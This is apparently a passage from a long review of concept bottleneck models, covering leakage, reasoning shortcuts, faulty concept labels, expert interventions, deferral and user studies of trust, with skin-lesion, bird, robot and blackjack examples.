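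Maps of contributing pixels share some weaknesses with saliency maps, and Furby warns that they can mislead when used alone. A stronger test is to hide part of the picture and check which concept predictions change. Furby describes two such studies. Heidemann and colleagues (2023) hid the part of a bird that belonged to one concept and counted how often the model stopped predicting another. They found that a model may use one concept as a stand-in for another if the two are highly correlated in the training data. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman and colleagues also hid the part that belonged to the concept itself, and the model's concept predictions hardly changed. If a model still predicts a wing's colour when the wing is hidden, it must be inferring the colour from something else.

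Such an inference is often reasonable. A birdwatcher who recognises a mallard by its head can state the colour of its wings even when they are hidden. But the model's explanation then uses the wing colour as a reason for classifying the bird as a mallard, which is circular because the model inferred the colour from the species. In medicine, this kind of inference can be dangerous. A model that infers a heart condition from a pacemaker (Furby's example) may fail on undiagnosed patients, just like one that infers a collapsed lung from a chest drain.

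Furby argues that earlier work relied on unsuitable data and so was too quick to blame the design of bottleneck models. The bird labels describe species, and in the everyday photographs that Raman and colleagues also used, which objects appear depends heavily on the scene, with bicycles often appearing on roads. The near-perfect results with playing cards support Furby's view that bottleneck models can learn to use the right part of an image, but they need accurate labels and data in which each concept appears with many different other concepts.

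The second requirement is easy to meet with cards but hard with patients, because a disease causes their signs to occur together. Developers can look for the rare patients who have one sign without the other, or edit pictures to remove one sign. If neither is possible, the visual examples in a prototype-grounded concept model may at least make the fault easier to see.

### Right answers from wrong concepts

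Some models have clean concept values but still predict the wrong concepts, because the wrong ones lead to the right answers. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. It is a particular risk when a model must apply a fixed rule to its concepts and learns only from the final answers.

An invented rule for skin lesions is to recommend a biopsy if the lesion has streaks, a blue-white veil or both. The training data contain the correct recommendation for each lesion but no annotations for the two signs. One model could learn the following.

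| Signs in the lesion | Model's "streaks" | Model's "blue-white veil" | Biopsy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | No |
| Veil only | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Streaks only | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Both | 1 | 0 | Yes |

Every recommendation is correct, but the reported signs are wrong in all three rows that have any to report. Rounding the values changes nothing because they are already 0 and 1, and adding more lesions of the same kinds won't reveal the mistake.

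For every recommendation to be right, a lesion with neither sign must give two zeros, but each of the other three kinds of lesion can give any of the three combinations that lead to a biopsy. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways to get every recommendation right, only one of which reports both signs correctly for every kind of lesion.

The count also shows that a second task and partial annotations can together rule out every wrong assignment of the concepts when neither is enough alone. Suppose the same two concepts must also support a second rule, that a lesion with both signs is urgent. Lesions with both signs must then get a one for both concepts, and lesions with a single sign must get a one for exactly one concept. This leaves four possible assignments, one of which swaps the two names everywhere. If experts also annotate streaks, but not the veil, only the correct assignment remains. Annotating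 streaks without adding the second rule would also leave four.

An ordinary bottleneck model is better protected against wrong content because all its concepts have annotations. But the protection depends on how much weight the annotations have in training. With a weight as small as the 0.01 in Koh and colleagues' joint bird model, training may produce somewhat wrong concepts if they lead to better answers.

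### Faulty labels

A model can also learn its annotations exactly and still be wrong when the annotations don't match the images. The best-known example is Koh and colleagues' version of the bird collection, which gives every photograph of a species the same labels. Furby points out that these labels often contradict the picture. A bird's appearance can change with its sex and age, and a photograph may cut off its feet or tail. If the labels for mallards include a green head, a photograph of a brown female gets that label too.

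A model can match such a label only by inferring the green head from the species, so faulty labels teach it to use the wrong evidence. Concept accuracy won't reveal the problem because the test photographs are labeled the same way, so a model that correctly reported no green head for the female would score lower.

Annotating each photograph separately avoids this fault but may introduce others. Software labeled the training chest X-rays from radiologists' written reports, marking each finding as present, absent or uncertain. Furby followed a common practice and counted uncertain findings as present and unmentioned findings as absent. "Edema" in this model therefore means something like "the radiologist mentioned edema and did not rule it out". Radiologists often leave out findings that are irrelevant to the question they were asked, so some of the absent labels are probably wrong. The test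 labels were better because eight radiologists had annotated those X-rays directly.

Furby's rule for developers is that a concept marked as present must be visible in the picture. Labels from a vision-language model can also break this rule, since a photograph that resembles photographs of streaky lesions could get a high value for "streaks" without showing any. The sample of labels that experts check should therefore include labels for pictures in which the sign is hidden or the features that usually appear with it are missing.

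### A defence of leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that eliminating leakage, which most researchers treat as a fault to fix, would make bottleneck models useless for many real tasks, because the list of concepts is rarely complete. If the list omits "scales", for example, a model can't reliably recognise reptiles from the remaining concepts, however well it predicts them. Experts can't foresee every concept that a task will need, and annotating more of them is expensive. An accurate model must therefore get the missing information from somewhere else.

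Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it supplies this information without disturbing the named concepts. The definition divides the model's representation into a part for each concept, C̄ᵢ, and a remainder, *R*. It uses conditional mutual information, *I*(*A*; *B* | *C*), which is how much *A* reveals about *B* to someone who already knows *C*. With *X* for the picture, *Y* for the answer and *C* for the correct concept values, there are two requirements:

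- Sufficiency: *I*(*Y*; *R* | *C*) ≈ *I*(*Y*; *X* | *C*). The remainder contains everything the picture reveals about the answer beyond the named concepts.
- Localisation: *I*(*Y*; C̄ᵢ | everything else in the representation) ≈ *I*(*Y*; *C*ᵢ | the other concepts). What a concept contributes to the answer lies in its own part and is not repeated elsewhere.

To encourage both sufficiency and localisation, developers can replace all of a model's concept values with the correct ones during training and penalise any wrong answers it then gives. This encourages sufficiency directly. Espinosa Zarlenga expects localisation to follow because a network tends to learn the simpler of two solutions, and using the supplied values is simpler than storing the same information twice.

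The main experiment used the bird photographs with only 22 of the 112 concepts. A strict bottleneck model identified 47.6% of the birds. A hybrid model with the same 22 concepts plus 500 unnamed activations identified 73.3% when trained with the penalty. Its concept predictions were almost as good as the strict model's (93.7% against 93.9%, on a scale where guessing gives 50%). Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species in the two models. On average, 4.31 of the five matched, about as many as between two strict models trained from different random starting points (4.45). Without the penalty, only 2.01 of the hybrid model's top five matched the strict model's.

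This is good evidence that a leaky model can use its named concepts in much the same way as a strict one, but weaker evidence that those concepts explain its answers. The 500 other activations may each have a small weight, but they need not stay between 0 and 1 as the concept values do, so together they could still outweigh the five largest. They made the hybrid model right about 26 percentage points more often, and the additional right answers depended on information missing from the list of concepts.

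Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model, leaky or not, can fully explain its predictions when the concept list is incomplete. This seems to confuse explaining the bird's species with explaining the model's answer. A strict model with clean concept values can't explain why the bird is a mallard if that depends on a missing concept. But it can fully explain why it answered "mallard", because it computed the answer only from the listed values. Its answers are worse, but complete explanations may matter more to a dermatologist who wants to check the model's reasons than to a user who only wants the answer.

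The defence is more convincing for a hybrid model, which keeps the extra information in a separate place, than for leakage hidden inside a concept's value. If the predictor is linear, the explanation can include one more row:

| Concept | Contribution |
|---|---|
| (starting value) | −1.9 |
| Streaks | +0.3 |
| Irregular network | +1.2 |
| Evidence without a name | +0.9 |
| **Score** | **+0.5** |

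In this invented case, the dermatologist can see that the unnamed evidence raised the score from −0.4 to +0.5 and so determined the answer. She doesn't know what that evidence was, but she knows that the two signs weren't enough. If the same 0.9 had been hidden in the value for "streaks", she would have looked for streaks that weren't there.

Espinosa Zarlenga accepts only one group of objections to leakage as legitimate. Leakage may make corrections unreliable when new pictures differ from the training data, and may help a model exploit accidental correlations. But the paper regards shortcuts as a problem of neural networks in general.

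### Does benign leakage stay benign?

The definition's two requirements, localisation and sufficiency, don't guarantee that a model's answers improve, or at least don't get worse, when a person corrects a wrong concept value. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*. In their counterexample, the encoder gets a concept wrong with probability *p*. Localisation holds exactly, and sufficiency fails only by an amount that shrinks to zero as *p* does, yet correcting the concept can increase the average error by an arbitrarily large amount.

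The predictor learns from the encoder's mistakes as well as its successes. Suppose an encoder tends to miss streaks in dark photographs. The predictor may learn to compensate by adding 3 to the melanoma score whenever the unnamed activations indicate a dark photograph with certain other features. If a dermatologist then corrects "streaks" from 0 to 1, the model adds 3 for the streaks and still adds the 3 that compensated for missing them.

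Espinosa Zarlenga had partly conceded this point in the position paper, which says that no property of the concept values alone can guarantee useful corrections, since whether a correction helps also depends on the predictor. The paper relies on the training penalty to produce a suitable predictor. Verghese and colleagues' experiments also test this penalty, which makes them at least as important as the proof. The team trained hybrid models on 80 lists of 50 bird concepts, then corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders.

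| Training | Change in error after all 50 corrections | Orders in which the error at some point exceeded its starting value | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | +0.0198 | – | 77.9% |
| Penalty for errors after all corrections | −0.0019 | 91.2% | 78.2% |
| Additional penalty for each harmful step | – | 51.4% | 78.1% |

With Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty, correcting all 50 concepts reduced the error slightly, as intended. But in more than nine out of ten orders of correction, the error was at some point higher than with no corrections at all. Most users would stop before correcting every concept. Verghese and colleagues propose an additional penalty that applies whenever correcting one more concept increases the error. It reduced the average worst increase from 0.0054 to 0.0004, with almost no loss of accuracy.

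These increases are small, and an order counts as harmful if even one of its many steps raised the error above its starting value. They are also averages over all the photographs, so a correction could still harm an individual answer much more. Harm was more common when the list of concepts left more of the task unexplained, which is when the defence of leakage applies. Verghese and colleagues point out that a complete list would not remove the problem entirely, because correcting one concept without changing those that usually occur with it can produce a combination absent from the predictor's training data. They corrected concepts in random orders, whereas a doctor would start with the signs she considers most important, so the same model could do better or worse with her corrections.

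## Can experts correct a model by changing its concepts?

In a concept bottleneck model, a person who finds a wrong concept value can replace it and have the model recompute the answer. Researchers call this an intervention. In the skin-lesion example, the encoder gave a photograph 0.1 for streaks and 0.6 for irregular network, which led to a melanoma probability of 0.40. Suppose a dermatologist looks at the photograph and sees clear streaks. She sets their value to 1, and the predictor computes

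score = −1.9 + 3 × 1 + 2 × 0.6 = 2.3

The melanoma probability rises to 0.91. She only had to recognise streaks, without knowing their weight or making the diagnosis herself.

Concepts found in an already trained network are harder for experts to change. Koh and colleagues point out that even if some combination of activations predicts streaks well, it is unclear how to change the activations so that the network revises only its estimate of streaks.

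An intervention changes a number in the model, and that number need not represent a cause of the patient's disease. Koh and colleagues give the example of knee swelling. Swelling does not cause arthritis, but the two often occur together, so correcting the model when it has missed swelling can still improve its estimate.

The predictor uses whatever value the expert enters, even if it is wrong. If the dermatologist has mistaken something else for streaks, the correct value is 0 and the probability should fall to 0.33, but the model will still output 0.91. Interventions can therefore help only if experts are right about the concepts that the model gets wrong.

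### Corrections from an answer key

In 2020, Koh and colleagues tested interventions on their knee X-rays and bird photographs, using a program instead of radiologists or birdwatchers. The program replaced the model's prediction of a concept with the correct value from the dataset's annotations. On the X-rays, replacing two of the ten predicted concept values reduced the typical error in the arthritis grade from more than 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. Radiologists use these same concepts to assign the grade, so the improvement is unsurprising.

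For the birds, the program replaced related attributes together, such as all the values for wing colour, and only if the part was visible in the photograph. Accuracy improved substantially, but only after several such replacements. Koh and colleagues call these results optimistic because they depend on the assumptions that experts never misidentify a concept and that all birds of a species look alike. They see the X-ray results as a hint that a radiologist and a model might do better together than either alone, but say that studies with people are needed to show this.

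The experiments show that a model's accuracy before correction does not reliably predict how much corrections will help. On the X-rays, independent training gave slightly less accurate grades than the other methods before correction but the most accurate ones once all ten concepts were correct, since its predictor had learned from correct values. A jointly trained model that gave the concepts very little weight (λ = 0.01) became slightly less accurate when it received correct values. Corrections also helped less when the predictor was linear than when it was a small network, and the researchers could not explain why. This is inconvenient for experts, who can read a linear predictor's explanation as a short sum.

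### A task with a known rule

If a correction fails on real photographs, the cause could be the model, the annotations or a missing concept. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) built an artificial task in which they could tell these causes apart. The models sort drawings of fictional robots into two types, Glorps and Drents. A formula adds points towards "Glorp" for a closed mouth, a round body, a round head, antennae, triangular ears and pointy feet, and subtracts points for knees and elbows. The models receive pictures only 32 pixels wide, and at that size their knee detector does no better than chance.

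An ordinary network gets 88% of the robots right. The researchers compared it with bottleneck models that used different lists of concepts:

- The right list contains seven concepts from the formula.
- The incomplete list replaces "pointy feet" with the six specific foot shapes in the training pictures. The test pictures contain ten shapes, so for 40% of the test robots no concept on the list describes the feet.
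- Three automated lists rely on CLIP, a general vision-language model, to label the pictures. One contains the same concepts as the incomplete list, a language model wrote another, and the last consists of single words.

Corrections came from the true values or from a simulated expert who is right 80% of the time on each concept, including knees. The table shows the bottleneck model's accuracy when it receives values for at most one concept per robot, or for every concept of the robots chosen for correction.

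| Concept list | No corrections | True values, one concept | True values, all concepts | Simulated expert, one concept | Simulated expert, all concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 84.5% | 91.8% | 92.0% | 88.6% | 86.0% |
| Incomplete | 77.6% | 83.5% | 85.7% | 81.8% | 80.5% |
| Incomplete, CLIP labels | 71.9% | 60.8% | 53.6% | 57.6% | 52.3% |
| Written by a language model | 72.7% | 66.6% | 64.1% | 61.9% | 55.4% |
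| Single words | 74.2% | 71.1% | 68.4% | 68.3% | 58.7% |

With the right list of concepts and their true values, the bottleneck model overtakes the ordinary network, and one correction per robot is enough for almost all of the gain. The knees concept needs correcting most often. The corrections work mainly because they supply information the model could not get from its small picture.

The simulated expert does best when correcting only one concept. An expert who is right 80% of the time improves on a knee detector that is right half the time, but lowers accuracy on any concept that the model already detects correctly more than 80% of the time. Correcting every concept therefore lowers the model's accuracy from 88.6% to 86.0%, below that of the ordinary network.

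Skirzyński and colleagues also had a language model supply the corrections, working from larger pictures. It was right about as often as the simulated expert, around 80% of the time, but it achieved only 11% of the gain from perfect corrections, compared with the expert's 42%. Its mistakes were mostly about knees, which it got right only half the time. When the researchers swapped only the two sets of answers about knees, the results reversed. With one correction per robot, for example, the language model's result rose from 83.9% to 88.5% and the expert's fell from 88.6% to 84.0%. An expert's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how useful the corrections will be. A dermatologist whose strength is recognising signs that the model already detects well would add almost nothing.

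### When the list is incomplete

With the incomplete list, the bottleneck model stays about two percentage points behind the ordinary network even after perfect corrections. It classifies 92% of the robots whose foot shape is on the list correctly, but only 77% of the rest. For the rest, all six foot concepts are correctly marked "absent", so an expert has nothing to correct, and the model still can't determine whether the feet are pointy. A dermatologist would have the same problem if the decisive sign were missing from the model's list.

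Other designs let information from the picture bypass the list, like the hybrid models that Espinosa Zarlenga defends. Skirzyński and colleagues tested three of them, and none did better than the ordinary network with the incomplete list. Each failed in its own way:

- The concept embedding model represents each concept by a vector instead of a single number. Its vectors did contain the shape of unfamiliar feet, and a classifier trained on such robots could read it with 99% accuracy. But a classifier trained only on familiar feet managed between 30% and 90%, so the model's own predictor had no reliable way to use the information.
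- A probabilistic version replaces a corrected concept with a standard vector for "present" or "absent". For knees, which its detector can't recognise, the two vectors are almost identical, so the correction removes information from the picture and adds hardly any.
- An energy-based version uses one encoding of the picture for both the concepts and the answer. Learning the incomplete concepts made this encoding less useful, and without them the model was eight points more accurate.

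### Why automated concepts can't take corrections

With the automated lists, even correcting concepts to their true values reduces the bottleneck model's accuracy. To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues rounded each model's own concept probabilities, entering "present" for those above 0.5 and "absent" for the rest. This adds no information, so a prediction that depends only on which concepts are present should stay the same.

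Accuracy stayed the same for the bottleneck models with the right list and those with the incomplete list. The models with automated concepts lost 11.3, 7.8 and 5.2 percentage points on the robots concerned. When their original values were replaced with true ones, they lost 14.7, 7.8 and 5.2 points, so most or all of the damage came from the replacement itself, whatever the new values were. The predictors had been relying on leakage in the exact scores, and any correction erases that leakage.

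The same happened with real skin lesions. The researchers took a collection in which clinicians had annotated seven signs and compared a bottleneck model trained on those annotations with one that used automatic labels.

| Correct values supplied for | Clinicians' annotations | Automatic labels |
|---|---|---|
| No signs | 69.0% | 69.7% |
| Up to 1 sign | 72.5% | 62.4% |
| Up to 2 signs | 73.6% | 60.0% |
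| Up to 5 signs | 83.8% | 60.2% |
| All signs | 83.8% | 68.8% |

Before any correction, the two models look equally good, so a clinic that compared only their accuracy could easily choose the cheaper one. Its dermatologists would then make the diagnoses worse by correcting the signs. The test with the model's own answers is a simple way to detect this problem before anyone uses the model, and it requires no concept annotations.

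The robot results depend on the expert being equally likely to make a mistake on every concept, which is unlikely in practice. Skirzyński and colleagues also warn that results on their simplified tasks may overestimate performance on real data. The causes they identify are more likely to apply to real data than the percentages are.

### Who notices the mistake?

Before experts can correct a value, someone has to notice that it might be wrong. A doctor could check every concept for every patient, but then the model would save her little work. In the robot task, a program used the model's own concept probabilities to estimate how likely a correction was to change the answer, and requested one only if that chance exceeded 20%.

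This rule would miss the error in the melanoma example. Suppose the clinic treats any probability above 0.5 as suspicious. Correcting streaks would change the answer only if they are present, and the model's probability for that is 10%. For irregular network, the chance of a change is 60%, since confirming that sign would raise the melanoma probability from 0.40 to 0.60. The program would therefore ask the dermatologist about irregular network and leave the wrong value for streaks alone, because a rule based on the model's own probabilities can find uncertain predictions but not confident mistakes.

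Such a rule is better suited to routine work, where the aim is to avoid checking everything. In a second task, Skirzyński and colleagues had models decide whether completed Sudoku boards were valid, using 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. The models had to be 99% accurate on the boards they decided and pass the rest to a person. The bottleneck model decided 79.8% of the boards without help, while an ordinary network decided 2.6%. When a person checked up to three concepts on each unresolved board, the bottleneck model's share rose to 84.0%, which saved 81.9% of the work after subtracting the effort of checking. Checking every concept on those boards resolved more of them, but the added effort cut the average saving to 74.5%, which varied widely between runs.

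Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, train the model itself to decide when to ask. For each concept and for the final answer, it can either make a prediction or defer to a person. The ideal training goal charges 1 for every wrong value and a fixed cost λ for every request, so deferring is worthwhile when

chance that the model is wrong > chance that the person is wrong + λ

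If λ is 0.1 and the model has a 30% chance of being wrong about streaks, the question should go to a dermatologist who is wrong 15% of the time but not to one who is wrong 25% of the time. To learn when to hand over the question, the model needs examples of the dermatologist's answers as well as the correct ones.

The option to defer helped a great deal on small everyday photographs with an incomplete list of concepts. The listed concepts were not enough to tell deer from cats, for example, but people could tell them apart. When requests carried no penalty, the model and the people together got 98.4% right, and the model still gave 81.6% of the final answers. At λ = 0.5, accuracy fell to about 83%, close to that of an ordinary bottleneck model. For these photographs, Pugnana and colleagues used real people's answers to the final question but assumed that people would never be wrong about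 a concept.

They dropped that assumption for the bird photographs, where they simulated human answers from how sure the original annotators had been. With these answers, deferring concepts had no advantage over deferring only the final answer. In one photograph of a sparrow, the model deferred five of the 112 concepts. These five described parts that were hard to see, such as a belly partly hidden by grass. The human answers led the model to the right species even though some were wrong. But people also find such parts hard to identify, whereas the simulated expert could identify the robots' knees much better than the model could.

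### Experts who are unsure

An intervention usually sets a concept's value to 0 or 1, but the expert may not be certain. For example, they can't tell the colour of a bird's back from a photograph that shows only its front. Because a concept value is a probability, the expert could enter 0.7 for "probably". Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, investigated how such values affect existing models.

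In simulations with chest X-rays and handwritten digits, models trained only on labels given with full certainty benefited much less from corrections when the corrections were uncertain. Training on uncertain labels made models more robust, but too much uncertainty in training was harmful.

Doubt expressed in words is also hard to convert into numbers. The original bird annotators could mark an answer as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". Collins and colleagues had to choose a number for "probably", and their choice sometimes changed the results greatly. In the melanoma example, taking "probably streaks" as 0.6 gives a melanoma probability of 0.75, while taking it as 0.9 gives 0.88. It can also be unclear what the doubt is about. An annotator unsure whether a beak is dagger-shaped or pointed may be certain that it isn't rounded, and spreading the doubt over every possible shape made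 the corrections considerably less useful.

To get more precise answers, Collins and colleagues asked 89 people on Prolific, a website for paid studies, to give probabilities. Each person described two birds in 28 respects, such as beak shape and wing colour, by choosing the plausible options and dragging bars to show how likely each was. About half of the photographs were ones the models tended to get wrong. Most participants were reasonably well calibrated, meaning that their probabilities roughly matched how often they were right, but a few were far off. On average, participants chose values too close to 0 and 100%, perhaps to save effort. Some answers that were counted as errors may have been correct, because the researchers compared them with typical values for the species, not with the individual bird.

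They then entered these answers into trained models. Some answers corrected a wrong species prediction, and others made a correct prediction wrong. The participants weren't bird experts and never saw the models' predictions, so the study shows how models respond to human uncertainty rather than how people correct models. Dermatologists would presumably do better with skin lesions, but they agree only moderately on whether a lesion has streaks, so they too would often have reason to enter a value between 0 and 1.

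### Corrections that last

An intervention affects one answer for one patient. If the dermatologist uploads the same photograph tomorrow, the encoder will again predict 0.1 for streaks. Someone has to change the model to make the correction last.

One option is to change how the predictor uses a concept. For example, a developer can require that streaks never lower the melanoma score by keeping their weight at zero or above. Skirzyński and colleagues tested such a constraint on the robots by requiring the weight for knees to be zero or more, although knees count against "Glorp". They found that it can remove most of the benefit of interventions. No expert chose this constraint, but the researchers argue that a practitioner plausibly could, because both types of robot can have knees and the detector can't recognise them.

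Training set the weight to zero, so knees no longer affected the model's predictions. This seemed to help because the model no longer relied on a detector that did no better than guessing, but it also meant that correcting the value for knees had no effect. Correcting every concept improved the constrained model's accuracy by only one or two percentage points, compared with about eight for the unconstrained model, which ended up more accurate. Anyone who adds expert knowledge to a predictor should therefore test it with corrected concepts as well as predicted ones.

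Experts can also give feedback on a model's explanations, which developers can use to retrain the model. *Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2020) explains why this feedback should be about concepts. In a well-known test, each handwritten digit has its own colour in the training pictures, but the colours change in the test pictures. A simple network gets 100% of the training pictures right but only 23% of the test pictures. When it mistakes a zero for a nine because the zero has the colour that nines had in training, the saliency map correctly highlights the zero, so a person who can only mark regions of the picture has nothing to correct.

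Their own system first describes a scene as a table of objects, with columns for properties such as size, shape, material and colour. A second part of the system uses the table to classify the scene, and its explanation shows how much each entry contributed. Suppose the correct rule is "a large cube and a large cylinder", but every large cube in the training pictures is grey. The explanation will show that the model relies on grey. The user can reply with a rule such as "never focus on the color", which the system turns into a table that marks the entries concerned. Retraining then minimises

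error in the answers + λ × (disagreement with feedback on image regions) + (1 − λ) × (disagreement with feedback on concepts)

Here λ sets how much each kind of feedback counts. A rule can apply to one picture, all pictures of a class or the whole collection, so the user doesn't have to repeat it for each picture. Stammer and colleagues report that, in artificial scenes, such feedback stopped their model from relying on the misleading properties.

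The eye doctor in Kim and colleagues' study wanted to make this kind of correction. Her advice concerned one type of aneurysm at one level of the disease, so it would fit a rule for a single class. The system would still need a reliable concept for the aneurysm, which is harder to get from retinal photographs than a cube's colour is from a drawing.

Single edits can also have lasting effects if developers collect them. Pugnana and colleagues mention a method by Steinmann and colleagues (2024) that uses interventions as new training labels. If dermatologists keep changing "streaks" from 0.1 to 1 in similar photographs, the encoder can learn from those cases. But a wrong rule or label can affect every later patient, whereas a wrong edit affects only one. It would therefore be sensible to have a second expert review feedback before developers use it for training.

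### Is this a discussion?

Concepts are meant to let experts discuss a model's reasoning in their own terms, and interventions partly achieve this. As Koh and colleagues note, a radiologist can check whether a model would still predict severe arthritis if the joint space were not too narrow. She can change one concept at a time and see exactly how the prediction changes.

When the dermatologist disagrees with a value, however, she corrects it as she would an entry on a form. Suppose she enters 1 for streaks where the model had 0.1. A colleague who saw no streaks might point out that the dark lines are hairs, and she might change her mind. The bottleneck model uses her value without showing her why the encoder's estimate was so low.

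The model's "streaks" concept may also differ from the dermatologist's. Her correction will then fix this answer, but the same error will recur on the next similar lesion. An intervention supplies only a number, which doesn't show whether the model missed a feature or learned a different definition of the word.

Feedback on explanations is more like a discussion. The model outputs a reason, the expert objects to it in general terms, and the objection changes later answers, whose reasons the expert can then examine. Deferral adds another element of discussion by letting the model request the expert's input. Neither method lets the model justify a concept's value to an expert who is wrong about it. A deferring model can learn that a person is often mistaken about a concept, but it can only respond by no longer requesting that person's input on it.

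## Do people decide better and trust more wisely when they see concepts?

In most tests of interventions, a program or a simulated expert corrects the concept values. These tests show how a model's predictions change when its concept values improve, but a real doctor may overlook a wrong value, change a right one or follow the model without reading the concepts. Studies with real users test whether seeing concepts improves decisions.

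Many of these studies use lay people, who are easier to recruit than doctors, so the results may not hold for experts. A dermatologist can often diagnose a lesion without help and can check it for a sign given in the model's output, while a lay person may have little information besides the model's answer.

### What should a study measure?

Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, examined 82 studies with users. They note that most evaluations measure understanding, trust and performance, but that researchers have not agreed on how to define what they measure. For decisions that people make with a model's help, four measures matter most:

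- Stated trust is what people say about the model, usually by rating statements such as "I am wary of the system".
- Agreement is how often a person's final answer matches the model's.
- Team accuracy is how often the person's final answer is right when the model helps.
- Accuracy on the model's errors is how often the person is right when the model is wrong.

An invented example shows why more trust is not in itself a success. A model classifies 100 lesions as melanoma or harmless and gets 80 right. A dermatologist diagnoses the same lesions twice, once with only the model's answers and once with added explanations that make her trust the model more.

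| | Answers only | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers she follows (out of 80) | 70 | 76 |
| Wrong answers she follows (out of 20) | 10 | 16 |
| Agreement | 80% | 92% |
| Team accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy on the model's errors | 50% | 20% |

She now follows six more of the model's right answers and six more of its wrong ones, so her diagnoses are no better. If the model had been right less often, following it more would have made them worse.

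Team accuracy can also be misleading. A doctor who classifies 73 lesions correctly on her own can raise her score to 80 by copying the model every time, without catching any of its mistakes. To measure warranted trust, a study therefore also has to look separately at the cases the model gets wrong. Ideally, it compares the answers of people who had the model's help on those cases with the answers of people who had no help, because an image that misleads a model may mislead people too.

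People's stated trust in a model may not match how much they rely on it. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Gaube and colleagues (2021) in which clinicians said they were sceptical of AI advice but relied on it anyway.

### Lay people sorting emails and sparrows

Bogani and colleagues ran the largest test of concept bottleneck models with users, recruiting 705 lay people online. In one study, 363 participants classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, and in the other, 342 classified photographs as one of two sparrow species. Each person saw ten items, eight that the model had classified correctly and two incorrectly, and never learned which of their own answers were right.

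The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. The first had no help, the second saw only the model's answer, and the third also saw which of six concepts the model had detected. The fourth could click on a concept to switch it on or off and see whether the model's answer changed.

The concepts were clearer in the bird task than in the email task. It is fairly easy to see whether a sparrow has a striped chest, but whether an email has an "operational tone" is partly a matter of opinion. When two of the researchers labelled the concepts independently, they agreed on 90% of the labels for the birds and 74% of those for the emails.

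The table shows how often participants were right. The first three figures in the last column are estimates calculated from the other figures, not numbers reported in the paper. Because the other figures are rounded, each estimate could be off by four or five percentage points.

| Support | Emails | Sparrows | Sparrows, model right | Sparrows, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% | 74% | about 69% |
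| Model's answer | 81% | 79% | 85% | about 55% |
| Answer and fixed concepts | 83% | 82% | 90% | about 50% |
| Answer and changeable concepts | 83% | 83% | 89% | 60% |

In both studies, people who saw concepts did significantly better than people with no help, but not significantly better than people who saw only the model's answer. The groups with concepts scored only two or three points above the 80% they would have scored by always copying the model.

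The results on the model's errors differ between the tasks. With emails, participants who saw fixed concepts were right on 68% of the items the model got wrong, compared with 55% of those who saw only the model's answer. Both groups did about equally well when the model was right (about 87%), so the concepts seem to have helped people reject bad advice without making them reject good advice. This pattern is consistent with warranted trust, although the result only just reached significance (p = 0.047).

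The concepts offered no such protection with sparrows. All three kinds of help improved accuracy when the model was right. When it was wrong, people with help appear to have done worse than people without it, but none of those differences was significant.

Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept bottleneck models are more likely to help when people are unsure of the right answer, the concepts are objective and easy to understand, and people are willing to interact with the model. The first two conditions are plausible, but the studies can't separate them, because the sparrow task was both less familiar and based on clearer concepts. The email model was also poor at detecting some clear concepts, recognising only 7% of the test emails that asked the reader to open an attachment. The only significant evidence that concepts helped people resist the model's errors came from the email task,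 where the concepts were less clear.

The sparrow study's comparison with unaided participants also has a weakness. Bogani and colleagues excluded 196 people for failing an attention check, and 130 of them were in the group without help. The researchers suggest that this group was not used to reading text on the screen and overlooked the instructions hidden in it. Those who remained in the group may have been unusually attentive, in which case the study understates how much the model helped.

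### The people who never changed a concept

About a third of the participants who could change concepts never did so (31 of 87 with the emails and 30 of 86 with the sparrows). The rest mostly used the feature as intended. With sparrows, participants changed 33% of the concepts the model got wrong and only 5% of those it got right. With emails, the figures were 22% and 9%.

When Bogani and colleagues excluded the people who never changed anything, accuracy in the interactive sparrow group rose from 83% to 86%. This was significantly higher than the 79% accuracy in the group that saw only the model's answer (p = 0.049). The result is the main support for the paper's claim that interaction can help people more than a prediction alone.

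Random assignment made the groups comparable, but removing a third of one group introduced self-selection. People who click on concepts may also look at the birds more carefully, and the comparison group still included people who would never have clicked. Bogani and colleagues accept that self-selection may explain part of the result, but they doubt that it explains all of it, because the same exclusion did not produce a comparable improvement with the emails.

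Their supplementary tables weaken this reply. In the email study, the interactive group's odds of a right answer were 1.65 times those of people with no help. Excluding the inactive people raised this to 2.04 times, as self-selection would predict, though the difference from the group that saw only the model's answer was still not significant. A fairer test would require a random half of the participants to check every concept before answering.

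The exclusion also shows that trust and accuracy can diverge, so measuring only trust can make useful help look like a failure. The groups with help did not differ significantly on the full trust questionnaire in either study. But people who had changed at least one concept gave lower ratings to the statement that the system could do the task better than a human novice. In the sparrow study, their median rating was 4 out of 7, compared with 5 for people who saw only the model's answer. These participants were the most accurate, and perhaps rated the model lower because they had seen it get concepts wrong.

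Seeing concept errors may also lead people to reject correct advice. In an exploratory analysis of the sparrow data, people who could not change the concepts tended to reject correct answers more often when the model had misdetected more concepts. People who could change them showed no such tendency. The difference between the groups was only just significant, neither group's trend was significant on its own, and no picture had more than two concept errors.

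### Lay people playing blackjack

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) had already tested interventions in one study with lay participants and another with clinicians. The 104 lay participants, most of them university staff or students, played blackjack, a card game in which players try to get close to 21 without exceeding it. Based on the cards, a model suggested whether to take another card, stop or give up the hand. Its concepts included the player's total and the dealer's first card. The researchers counted a move as right if a published strategy guide recommended it, so luck in the game didn't affect the results.

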